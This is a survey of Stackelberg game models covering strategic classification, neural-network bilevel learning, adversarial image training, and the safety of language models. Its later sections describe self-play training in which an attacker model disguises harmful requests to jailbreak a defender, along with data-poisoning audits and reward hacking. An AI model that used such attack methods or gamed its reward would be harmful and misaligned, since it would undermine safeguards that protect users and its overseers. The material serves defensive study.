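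People may also not know the rule. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.7, but applicants think it is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. Someone at 0.6 would have to spend 0.5 for a half chance of approval, so he is indifferent, and anyone lower does not try. The bank again classifies everyone correctly, and applicants spend half as much as they do under a published cut-off of 0.8. But once they learn that the cut-off is 0.7, everyone from 0.5 upwards is approved. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrets leak, and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

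*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models a designer who chooses how much of the rule to reveal to people who have only a rough idea of it, and proves that choosing well is NP-hard in general. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reports that revealing nothing isn't always best, even for the institution.

People also misread rules they have been told. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, ran a user study in which participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or less even weights. They show that such mistakes can leave the firm worse off than if people read the rule correctly, because some deserving people fall short of the cut-off or give up, while some undeserving ones overshoot and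 get in.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call a rule over-defended if it guards against gaming that doesn't happen. In the loan example, if nobody games, a cut-off of 0.8 rejects half of the deserving applicants. If some people respond rationally and the rest do nothing, the best cut-off is 0.8 when more than half respond and 0.6 when fewer do. Lv and colleagues replace the rational applicant with one who fears losses and overweights small chances, as in prospect theory. Their model needs to match how people actually behave, but *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* still lists testing on real people as future work.

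## How are Stackelberg equilibria found when the players are neural networks?

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its parameters, which often number in the millions. For such a player, a commitment is one setting of all these numbers. If the follower is also a network, it has no finite list of replies, so the leader can't solve one linear program for each. Researchers instead treat the game as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another:

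maximise L(x, y) over x, where y maximises F(x, y) for that x.

Here x and y are the parameters of the leader and the follower. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, every Stackelberg game is a bilevel problem and vice versa. Networks learn by gradient steps, small changes to the parameters in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. This is difficult for the leader because its payoff also depends on how the follower will respond to each change.

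### The leader's total derivative

The duopoly, which von Stackelberg studied, shows how much the follower's response matters. Suppose a leader and a follower produce x and y units at no cost, and the price is 12 − x − y. The leader's profit is x(12 − x − y) and the follower's is y(12 − x − y).

If the leader treats y as fixed, its profit changes with x at the rate 12 − 2x − y. The follower's profit changes with y at the rate 12 − x − 2y. Both rates are zero when each firm makes 4 units, which is the Nash equilibrium. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

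But the follower cuts its output when the leader expands. Its best reply is r(x) = 6 − x/2, so it makes half a unit less for every extra unit from the leader. That raises the price by a half on all x units the leader sells, and the leader's true rate of gain is

(12 − 2x − y) + x/2.

When each firm makes 4 units, this rate is 2, so the leader should produce more. The rate reaches zero when the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes 3. The price is then 3, and the leader earns a profit of 18 and the follower 9.

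Nobody can write down r(x) for a neural network, but the implicit function theorem gives its slope without a formula for r. Let subscripts stand for derivatives, so that F_y is the rate at which the follower's payoff changes with y. At the follower's best reply, F_y(x, r(x)) = 0 for every x. Differentiating this equation with respect to x gives

F_yx + F_yy r′(x) = 0, so r′(x) = −F_yx / F_yy.

In the duopoly, F_yx is −1 and F_yy is −2, which gives the slope of −1/2 again. The leader's total derivative is therefore

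dL/dx = L_x + L_y r′(x) = L_x − L_y F_yx / F_yy.

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the effect through the follower. With many parameters, F_yy becomes the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each of the follower's parameters. Dividing by F_yy then becomes multiplying by its inverse, so the formula works only if F_yy is invertible. If the follower's payoff is flat around its best reply, the reply can jump, and then it has no slope.

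### Estimating the follower's response

The Hessian of a follower with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so its inverse is impractical to compute. One alternative is unrolling, in which the leader simulates some of the follower's training steps and differentiates through them. Suppose the leader in the duopoly simulates a follower that changes its output by 0.1 times F_y at each step. The table shows where the leader ends up if it estimates the slope this way while the actual follower always reaches its best reply.

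| Steps the leader simulates | Estimated slope of the reply | Leader's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 4.29 | 16.53 |
| 5 | −0.34 | 5.16 | 17.64 |
| 10 | −0.45 | 5.69 | 17.95 |
| Unlimited | −0.50 | 6 | 18 |

Ten steps give the leader nearly all of the gain, because its profit is almost flat near the peak. With a single step, the leader stops at neither the Nash nor the Stackelberg equilibrium. LOLA, a method from multi-agent learning, also looks one step ahead. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) point out in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that LOLA's stopping points need not be Nash or Stackelberg equilibria.

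Another approach computes only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, L_y, which is all the leader needs. This product is the v that solves F_yy v = L_y. An iterative solver can approximate v by multiplying the Hessian by a series of trial vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients. If the follower's payoff is nearly flat in some direction, v becomes huge and small errors dominate it. To address this, Fiez and colleagues add a small penalty on the follower's parameters, which gives its payoff some curvature in every direction.

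The approach that needs the least computation uses two learning rates. The follower takes large steps and the leader small ones, so the follower stays close to its best reply, and the leader follows only the direct effect L_x. In a zero-sum game, L_x is enough because F = −L, so L_y is zero wherever F_y is, and the second term of the total derivative vanishes at the follower's best reply. In the duopoly, however, a leader that follows L_x ends at 4 units and a profit of 16, no matter how fast the follower learns.

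Some recent methods use this shortcut outside zero-sum games. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a network that estimates the future reward from each action into two parts. The follower turns raw observations into features, and the leader turns the features into estimates. The leader minimises the average squared error of the estimates, and the follower minimises the variance of the errors. Since the average squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error, the follower's features still affect the leader's loss when the variance is at its minimum. Martinez and colleagues ignore this indirect effect because calculating it would take too much computation.

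They report faster learning and better final scores than standard methods on several benchmarks. But their convergence proof covers points where the leader's simplified update stops, and in the duopoly such a point would be the Nash equilibrium. The improvement may come from giving the follower a steadier target rather than from anticipating its response.

### Where the learning settles

Gradient methods use only local information, so they can usually find at best a local Stackelberg equilibrium, and there may be a better one far away. At a local equilibrium, the follower can't gain from any small change, and neither can the leader once the follower has adjusted to the leader's change. A point qualifies if F_y and dL/dx are both zero, F(x, y) curves downwards in y, and L(x, r(x)) curves downwards in x.

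*Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez et al., 2020) studies a leader that follows the total derivative and a follower that takes ordinary gradient steps at a higher learning rate. In zero-sum games with exact gradients and small enough steps, this process can settle stably only at local Stackelberg equilibria. If it starts close to one, its distance from the equilibrium stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor each step.

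The proof works because, in zero-sum games, a small error in the follower's position near an equilibrium has almost no effect on the leader's total derivative. The leader therefore learns as if the follower were already playing its best response. In other games the error changes the leader's next move, which in turn affects the follower, so the process can settle on a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, or circle without settling. Fiez and colleagues can still guarantee convergence in these games if learning starts near an equilibrium that meets an extra condition.

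The method was tested on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. With the generator as leader, a small GAN learned the covariances of a data set in fewer steps than when both networks took gradient steps simultaneously.

Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm*, use more curvature information. Their method pushes F_y and dL/dx towards zero together, and is attracted only to points where the curvature conditions hold. It found a valid local equilibrium in all 500 trials on nonconvex problems, in a median of 26 steps, compared with 456 for the next-fastest methods that also succeeded every time. But each step inverts a matrix with a row for every parameter of both players, so the method as it stands is impractical for large networks.

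### Why the order of play matters

In a finite zero-sum game, a leader who can randomize over its moves loses nothing by going first. A neural network commits to a single setting of its parameters, so it is more like a rock-paper-scissors player who has to announce one move. Going first is still harmless if the leader's loss is convex in its own parameters and concave in the follower's, but this is rarely true of neural networks.

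*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives an example in which the leader pays the follower sin(x + y). Whatever x the leader picks, the follower can choose y to make the payment 1. If the follower picks first, the payment is −1. The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because one of the players can always gain by changing their choice.

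In another of their examples, the leader minimizes −x² + 5xy − y² and the follower maximizes it. The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, since the leader could lower its cost by changing x while y stayed at zero. But the follower would reply with y = 2.5x, which would raise the leader's cost to 5.25x², so the leader's best commitment is x = 0. With very small gradient steps, the players circle (0, 0) forever if they learn at the same speed, converge to it if the follower learns faster, and move away from it if the follower learns more slowly.

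Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the follower's relative speed grows without limit, the points where gradient learning can settle stably become exactly the local solutions of the sequential game, except for some degenerate points where the follower's curvature vanishes. For any fixed speed ratio, the two sets of points differ in some games. Some games have no local solution, and finding a global solution is NP-hard.

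A local solution can also be much worse than it looks, because a follower that learns by gradient steps may not find its best reply. Suppose the leader chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimize 0.2xy − cos y, and the follower chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximize it. The leader's best choice is x = 0, where the follower is indifferent between y = π and y = −π and the leader's loss is 1. If the follower is at π, gradient steps lead the leader to reduce x until it reaches −1. The follower stays near π, and the leader's loss falls to about 0.39. A follower that searched more widely would move to near −π, and the leader's loss would be about 1.65.

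Jin and colleagues also analyse a leader that receives a nearly best reply at every step. Its gradient steps reach a point where it can make almost no first-order improvement, up to an error that depends on how far the replies fall short of the best. So a good global search by the follower protects the leader from the trap in the example, though the leader may still miss a better commitment elsewhere.

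### Image classifiers trained against attacks

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training treats this as a game in which the classifier commits to its parameters and the attacker then alters each image within a fixed limit. In the usual version, the attacker takes several gradient steps to raise the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The classifier then learns to lower the same loss on the altered images, so the game is zero-sum.

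Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker has the wrong objective. The attacker wants mistakes, and a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee one. Suppose there are ten labels, and the attacker can choose between two alterations of an image:

| | Probability of the correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Mistake? |
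|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alteration A** | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| **Alteration B** | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy can choose an alteration that raises the loss without causing a mistake. Robey and colleagues have it maximise the margin instead, which is the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. The classifier should still minimise cross-entropy, because that loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it limits the error rate. The two players therefore need different objectives. The resulting attack, BETA, searches separately for the best alteration towards each wrong label and uses the most successful one.

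They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with ten labels, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy against APGD, a strong attack that adjusts its own step size. "Best" is the classifier at the point in training when it did best on separate validation images, and "last" is the classifier at the end of training.

| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images, last | Accuracy under attack, best | Accuracy under attack, last |
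|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 75.4% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step cross-entropy attack | 83.2% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| MART, a refinement of the ten-step method | 77.2% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, ten steps | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, twenty steps | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The new objective barely raises peak robustness, but its accuracy under attack hardly falls as training continues, whereas the other methods lose about two points or more. It takes more computation, since BETA runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong label.

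A weak follower can badly mislead a leader. At the end of training, the classifier in the one-step row was right on 94% of images altered by the one-step attack it had trained against, but on none of those altered by APGD.

BETA also works well for testing existing classifiers. On nine of the most robust published models, its estimates of accuracy under attack were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a much slower combination of four attacks. But an existing attack that also targets one wrong label at a time matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine, so the result supports the choice of objective more than the algorithm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that restates the argument, describes the robustness of classifiers trained with BETA only as competitive.

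Because the classifier and the attacker now have different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the classifier's total derivative should include the attacker's response. BETA training leaves that response out. This may matter little, because strong attacks tend to push many pixels to the limit of the perturbation budget, where a small change in the classifier doesn't move them.

### Reinforcement learning

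In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, by trial and error from rewards. In the Stackelberg version, the leader commits to a policy and the follower learns its best reply. The standard procedure has an inner loop that trains the follower until it stops improving, and an outer loop that then changes the leader's policy a little and restarts the inner loop.

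*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) proves that a leader can fail to learn the best policy when the follower already knows its best reply to every policy. Suppose the players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and the leader's policy is to cooperate as long as the follower does and to retaliate if it defects. The follower's best reply is to cooperate, so the leader never retaliates and gets no feedback on the threat that makes the policy work. In the game constructed in the paper, the only feedback the leader gets about retaliation pushes it away from the best policy, and two standard learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients, both fail.

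Gerstgrasser and Parkes's solution is to start each training episode by asking the leader questions, such as what it would do after a defection. The follower works out its reply from the answers, and then the players play for reward. This lets the leader's learning algorithm connect its answer about defection with the reward that follows. They prove that the leader then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, whatever method the follower uses to turn answers into a reply. The leader must act in the game as it answered. In one test, learning failed because the leader could see a step counter, which can make its answers differ from its play.

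This design also makes the inner loop unnecessary. Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained one follower against many random leader policies, with the leader's answers as an extra input, so that it could respond to a new policy immediately. In 12 repeated games with two actions per player, the leader came close to the optimum after about 50,000 steps of play. They compare this with 1.28 billion steps for an earlier method, but that is the length of its whole training run. No learning curves exist for that run, so the method may have needed far fewer steps. A second method in the comparison needed at least 500,000 steps.

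They also tested a version of the video game Space Invaders in which one player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other, who earns ten times as much per hit. Whether the leader was the buyer or the seller, it learned to set a price that gave it most of the gains from trade. These tests are small by current standards. In the repeated games, the leader's answers to a handful of questions describe its entire policy, but no short list of questions can do that for a large network.

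Even without neural networks, the players' policies may not converge. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) studies players who repeatedly update a table of each action's estimated value. Their policies can cycle instead of reaching an equilibrium.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a modified game in which each player is penalised for straying from a reference policy. The follower learns faster than the leader, and under the paper's conditions the players' latest policies converge to the only Stackelberg equilibrium of the modified game. This equilibrium can differ from that of the original game. The proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

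## What do Stackelberg models add to the safety of language models?

When someone tries to get harmful answers from a language model, who leads depends on where the game starts. Within a conversation, the attacker leads by writing a prompt, and the model replies. If the game starts when the model is released, the developer leads by committing to all the model's replies at once, and attackers can study the model for months. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) starts the game at release, treating the released model as the defender's commitment and the attack as the best reply to it.

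The order of moves matters when the model can't tell who is asking. Suppose equal numbers of apprentice locksmiths and burglars might ask, in the same words, how to open a certain lock. An answer is worth 1 to the developer if it goes to an apprentice and −4 if it goes to a burglar, and a refusal is worth 0. A burglar gains 1 from an answer but loses 0.25 by asking.

If the model gives whichever reply is best given who is probably asking, it can't refuse everyone, because the burglars would then give up and it would do better to answer. It can't answer everyone either. In the Nash equilibrium, it answers a quarter of the time and a quarter of the burglars ask, which leaves the developer with 0. A developer who commits to answering slightly less than a quarter of the time keeps every burglar away and earns almost 0.25 per apprentice. In this game, the developer's gain from commitment exactly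 equals what the attacker gives up by asking, so it is almost zero if he can try again without giving up anything.

### Three ways to train against an attacker

Developers have usually collected attacks, trained the model to resist them, and started again when new ones appeared. Three recent methods train an attacker alongside the defender. In each, one language model rewrites a plain request to disguise its purpose, the defender answers, and another model judges the exchange. Some of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

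*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the contest between attacker and defender zero-sum. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single network plays both roles. The defender gets rewards for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

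In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the zero-sum game and the use of one network for attacker and defender. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless request. It also uses separate networks for the attacker and defender, because a network that writes attacks on request is itself unsafe.

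*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the attacker moves first by picking a prompt. In the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender replies optimally to every prompt it might receive. MAGIC uses two networks and freezes each one while the other learns.

### Do the theorems cover the trained models?

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores −1, the attacker would send that prompt every time and the defender would score −1.

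The argument is sound for a defender that always gives the same answer to a prompt, but language models usually draw their answers at random, and then it limits only the average score. Suppose the defender's equilibrium score is 0 and the attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender could answer that prompt helpfully and safely 60% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, scoring −1. The average is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the Nash equilibrium still holds. Wen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the defender to give a best reply even to prompts that nobody sends. Their proof needs only that every prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal.

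Neither theorem shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their training also uses rewards outside the zero-sum game, such as one for keeping the original request's intent. They interpret these rewards as penalties that approximate fixed rules. The two players also share a network, so an update changes both, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player can change its strategy alone. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium intractable for large models. Their defender trains only on prompts from the current attacker, so it isn't guaranteed to respond well to others.

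Paulus and colleagues claim only that an idealised form of their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. In that form, the defender's reply can depend on the original request and on whether it is harmful. The defender's best reply to a prompt is then the same whatever else the attacker does, so the attacker optimises against known replies, as a Stackelberg leader would. The trained defender sees only the disguised prompt and has to guess the original request and whether it is harmful. The attacker's role is to make that guess hard, and the idealised game removes the need for it.

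"Safe" in these proofs also means rated safe by the judge, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as a success for the defender.

### What the training achieved

The table shows results for all three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before and after training. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection that also supplied the plain requests for training.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
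|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | Zero-sum | Not zero-sum | Attacker first, safety rewards zero-sum |
| **Networks** | One in both roles | Two | Two |
| **Judge in the safety tests** | WildGuard | GPT-4o | Qwen3Guard |
| **Disguised harmful requests that succeed** | 86% → 49% | 70% → 9% | 70% → 20% |
| **Harmless requests that look harmful, answered** | 99% → 98% | 100% → 94% | 99% → 97% |
| **Win rate against a reference model on general requests** | 33.4% → 34.9% | 29.9% → 27.6% | 33.7% → 33.2% |

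The columns can't be ranked against each other, because the judges score even the untrained model differently. Two papers do compare methods directly. Paulus and colleagues found that 41% of the disguised requests succeeded against Self-RedTeam and 9% against AdvGame. Wen and colleagues measured 44% for Self-RedTeam and 20% for MAGIC. Neither paper tests the other's method.

The gains are smaller against some attackers that adapt to the finished model. Automated attackers that can hold a conversation still succeeded on 85% of requests to the MAGIC model, down from 95%. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop, from 88% to 80%. AdvGame did much better against a tool that keeps rewording a single prompt, which succeeded 7% of the time instead of 45%. Attacks made of unreadable text, which AdvGame wasn't designed to stop, succeeded slightly more often against it than against Self-RedTeam (25%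 versus 23%).

Helpfulness also depends on the model. After AdvGame training, Llama3.1-8B answered 70% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99%. With Self-RedTeam, it answered 73%.

Some of the improvement comes from the game rather than from extra safety training. On Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method with the same training against a fixed set of attacks. Disguised requests succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

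In AdvGame, having an opponent that keeps changing mattered less than other design choices. Freezing the attacker's skill raised the success rate of disguised requests from 8.5% to 16.6%. The rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and to 49.5% when the models generated practice data from their latest versions instead of a running average of recent ones.

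In MAGIC's own tests, the benefit of the full game was a model that resisted many attacks without becoming much less useful, though it wasn't the safest model tested. A defender trained on plain requests with no attacker let through 13% of disguised harmful requests, against 20% for the full method, but it answered only half of the harmless requests that looked harmful. A defender trained against a frozen attacker also let through 13%, but its win rate on general requests fell to 23%.

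None of the three methods trains the developer's model as a leader, because the defender improves against the current attacker without anticipating how attackers will adapt. In a zero-sum game, as the previous section explained, this is harmless if the attacker is always close to its best reply. A developer preparing for release would therefore want an attacker that learns much faster than the defender, but Self-RedTeam and AdvGame update both at every step.

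### After release

A developer can keep repairing a model that people already use. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when that is enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, testers find each open one with probability at least ε per round, every discovery leads to a working repair, and repairs last. The chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is then at most

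N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

With 10,000 attacks and ε at 1%, about 1,400 rounds give a 99% chance of closing them all.

The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the model can handle longer conversations or use more tools. Suppose two new attacks appear each round and the developer fixes one, in order of arrival. She eventually fixes each attack, but after 1,000 rounds, 1,000 attacks are still open, and an attacker needs only one.

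Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game in which a language model's developer first decides how much to spend on finding flaws before attackers do and on repairing the damage afterwards. The attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. They derive the lowest spending that deters the attacker, and show that, depending on the costs, the developer may do best to fund both activities, only one, or neither. In their simulations, faster repair could shorten break-ins without making them rarer.

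Their most doubtful assumption is that repairs last. They cite evidence that further training can undo a model's safety training, and if a repair fails, the attacker can again use the attack it blocked.

### Why the best reward may not be the true one

A developer also leads a game without an adversary. Alignment methods often use a reward model, which estimates how much a user would like each answer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour so that its text stays fluent. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat whoever supplies the reward model as the leader and the adjustment procedure as the follower. Other researchers have reversed these roles.

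The follower's best reply has an exact form. If the original model gives answer y with probability b(y) and the leader supplies the reward r(y), the adjusted probability is proportional to

b(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the quantal response formula with λ = 1/β, weighted by the model's old habits. Those habits are why an honest reward may fall short.

In their example, a model that is asked a political question gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

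| Reward supplied for the slanted and neutral answers | Neutral answers | User's average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, the true values | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3, exaggerated | 69% | 1.69 |

Even larger rewards would push the share of neutral answers towards 100%. But the model could then drift so far from its original behaviour that it might find badly written text that still scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward at some level B. They prove that the best reward for each prompt is then B for answers whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 for answers below it. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up with, because raising an answer's reward makes it more common, which helps only if the answer is better than average. In the example with B at 3, the threshold is 1.69, so only the neutral answer gets the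 full reward.

To estimate the threshold, the method draws ten answers from the original model, scores them and runs a binary search. A smoothed version of the rule works better in practice, because a hard threshold treats two nearly identical answers as opposites if they fall on opposite sides of it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters, steering the models' answers during generation instead of retraining the models. Steering with the unshaped reward raised the average reward by 0.15 to 2.11, and shaping added a further 0.10 to 0.32 across six comparisons. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as good as or better than the unshaped ones in about 67% of pairs. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often the shaped answers were better. They leave the use of shaped rewards in training to future work.

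The method also assumes that the reward model is a good measure of what users want. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer above the threshold, shaping gives that answer the maximum reward. Wang and colleagues report that their results held when they added noise to the reward model, but random noise is an easier test than a consistent bias.

### Audits as security games

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to decide which parts of AI development to check. The targets differ by stage:

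- During training, an attacker corrupts some of the data or human feedback, and an auditor rechecks a sample.
- Before release, reviewers divide their time among uses such as coding, medicine and law.
- In deployment, the operator assigns its more reliable and expensive models to some tasks, which leaves the others more exposed.

Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 corrupted documents were enough to affect a model, however large its training set. An auditor who inspects a random 1% of all documents, and recognises corruption when she sees it, has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250, but she removes only two or three on average. The audit therefore protects the model only if a single find leads her to the source, or if the risk of discovery deters the attacker.

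Suppose a developer evaluating a language model can do only one thorough review, which finds and fixes whatever is wrong in the area it covers. Let coding, medicine and law be the three targets of the earlier security game, so that the developer loses 5, 8 and 1 respectively if the model is misused in that area without review. As before, she should review coding with probability 0.62 and medicine with probability 0.38.

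This plan depends on knowing what attackers want. Airport police could ask security experts how much a terminal was worth to an attacker. Kim and colleagues say a language model's developer would have to estimate how much harm each corrupted sample or missed flaw causes, while the data, the models and the attackers keep changing.

Attackers will also see only part of the audit policy. Kim and colleagues consider it cautious to assume full observation, reasoning that a policy that works under partial leaks should also work under milder conditions. That is true in zero-sum games, but in the three-target game the defender loses more when the attacker can't see the odds, so the developer might do better to publish her audit rates.

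Many failures aren't attacks. Suppose a flaw turns up by chance, with probability 40% in coding, 40% in medicine and 20% in law. The expected harm is then greatest in medicine, and the developer has no reason to randomise.

| Chance of reviewing coding, medicine, law | Loss if an attacker chooses the area | Loss if the flaw arises by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 1.90 | 2.94 |
| 0.385, 0.615, 0 | 3.08 | 2.66 |
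| 0, 1, 0 | 5.00 | 2.20 |

Kim and colleagues use the adversary to model accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks, by assuming that failures occur where protection is weakest. The plan in the middle row is designed for this worst case, and it is not the best plan against either a real attacker or an ordinary accident. A developer who can estimate how often each kind of failure occurs would do better to weight the two columns by those estimates.

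The proposal also needs a list of separate targets, and the paper acknowledges that tasks with several steps don't divide up neatly. A model that writes code for a hospital could fail in coding, in medicine or only when the two are combined. The paper reports no experiment, so whether a game-theoretic audit would find more flaws than one planned by experienced reviewers remains untested.
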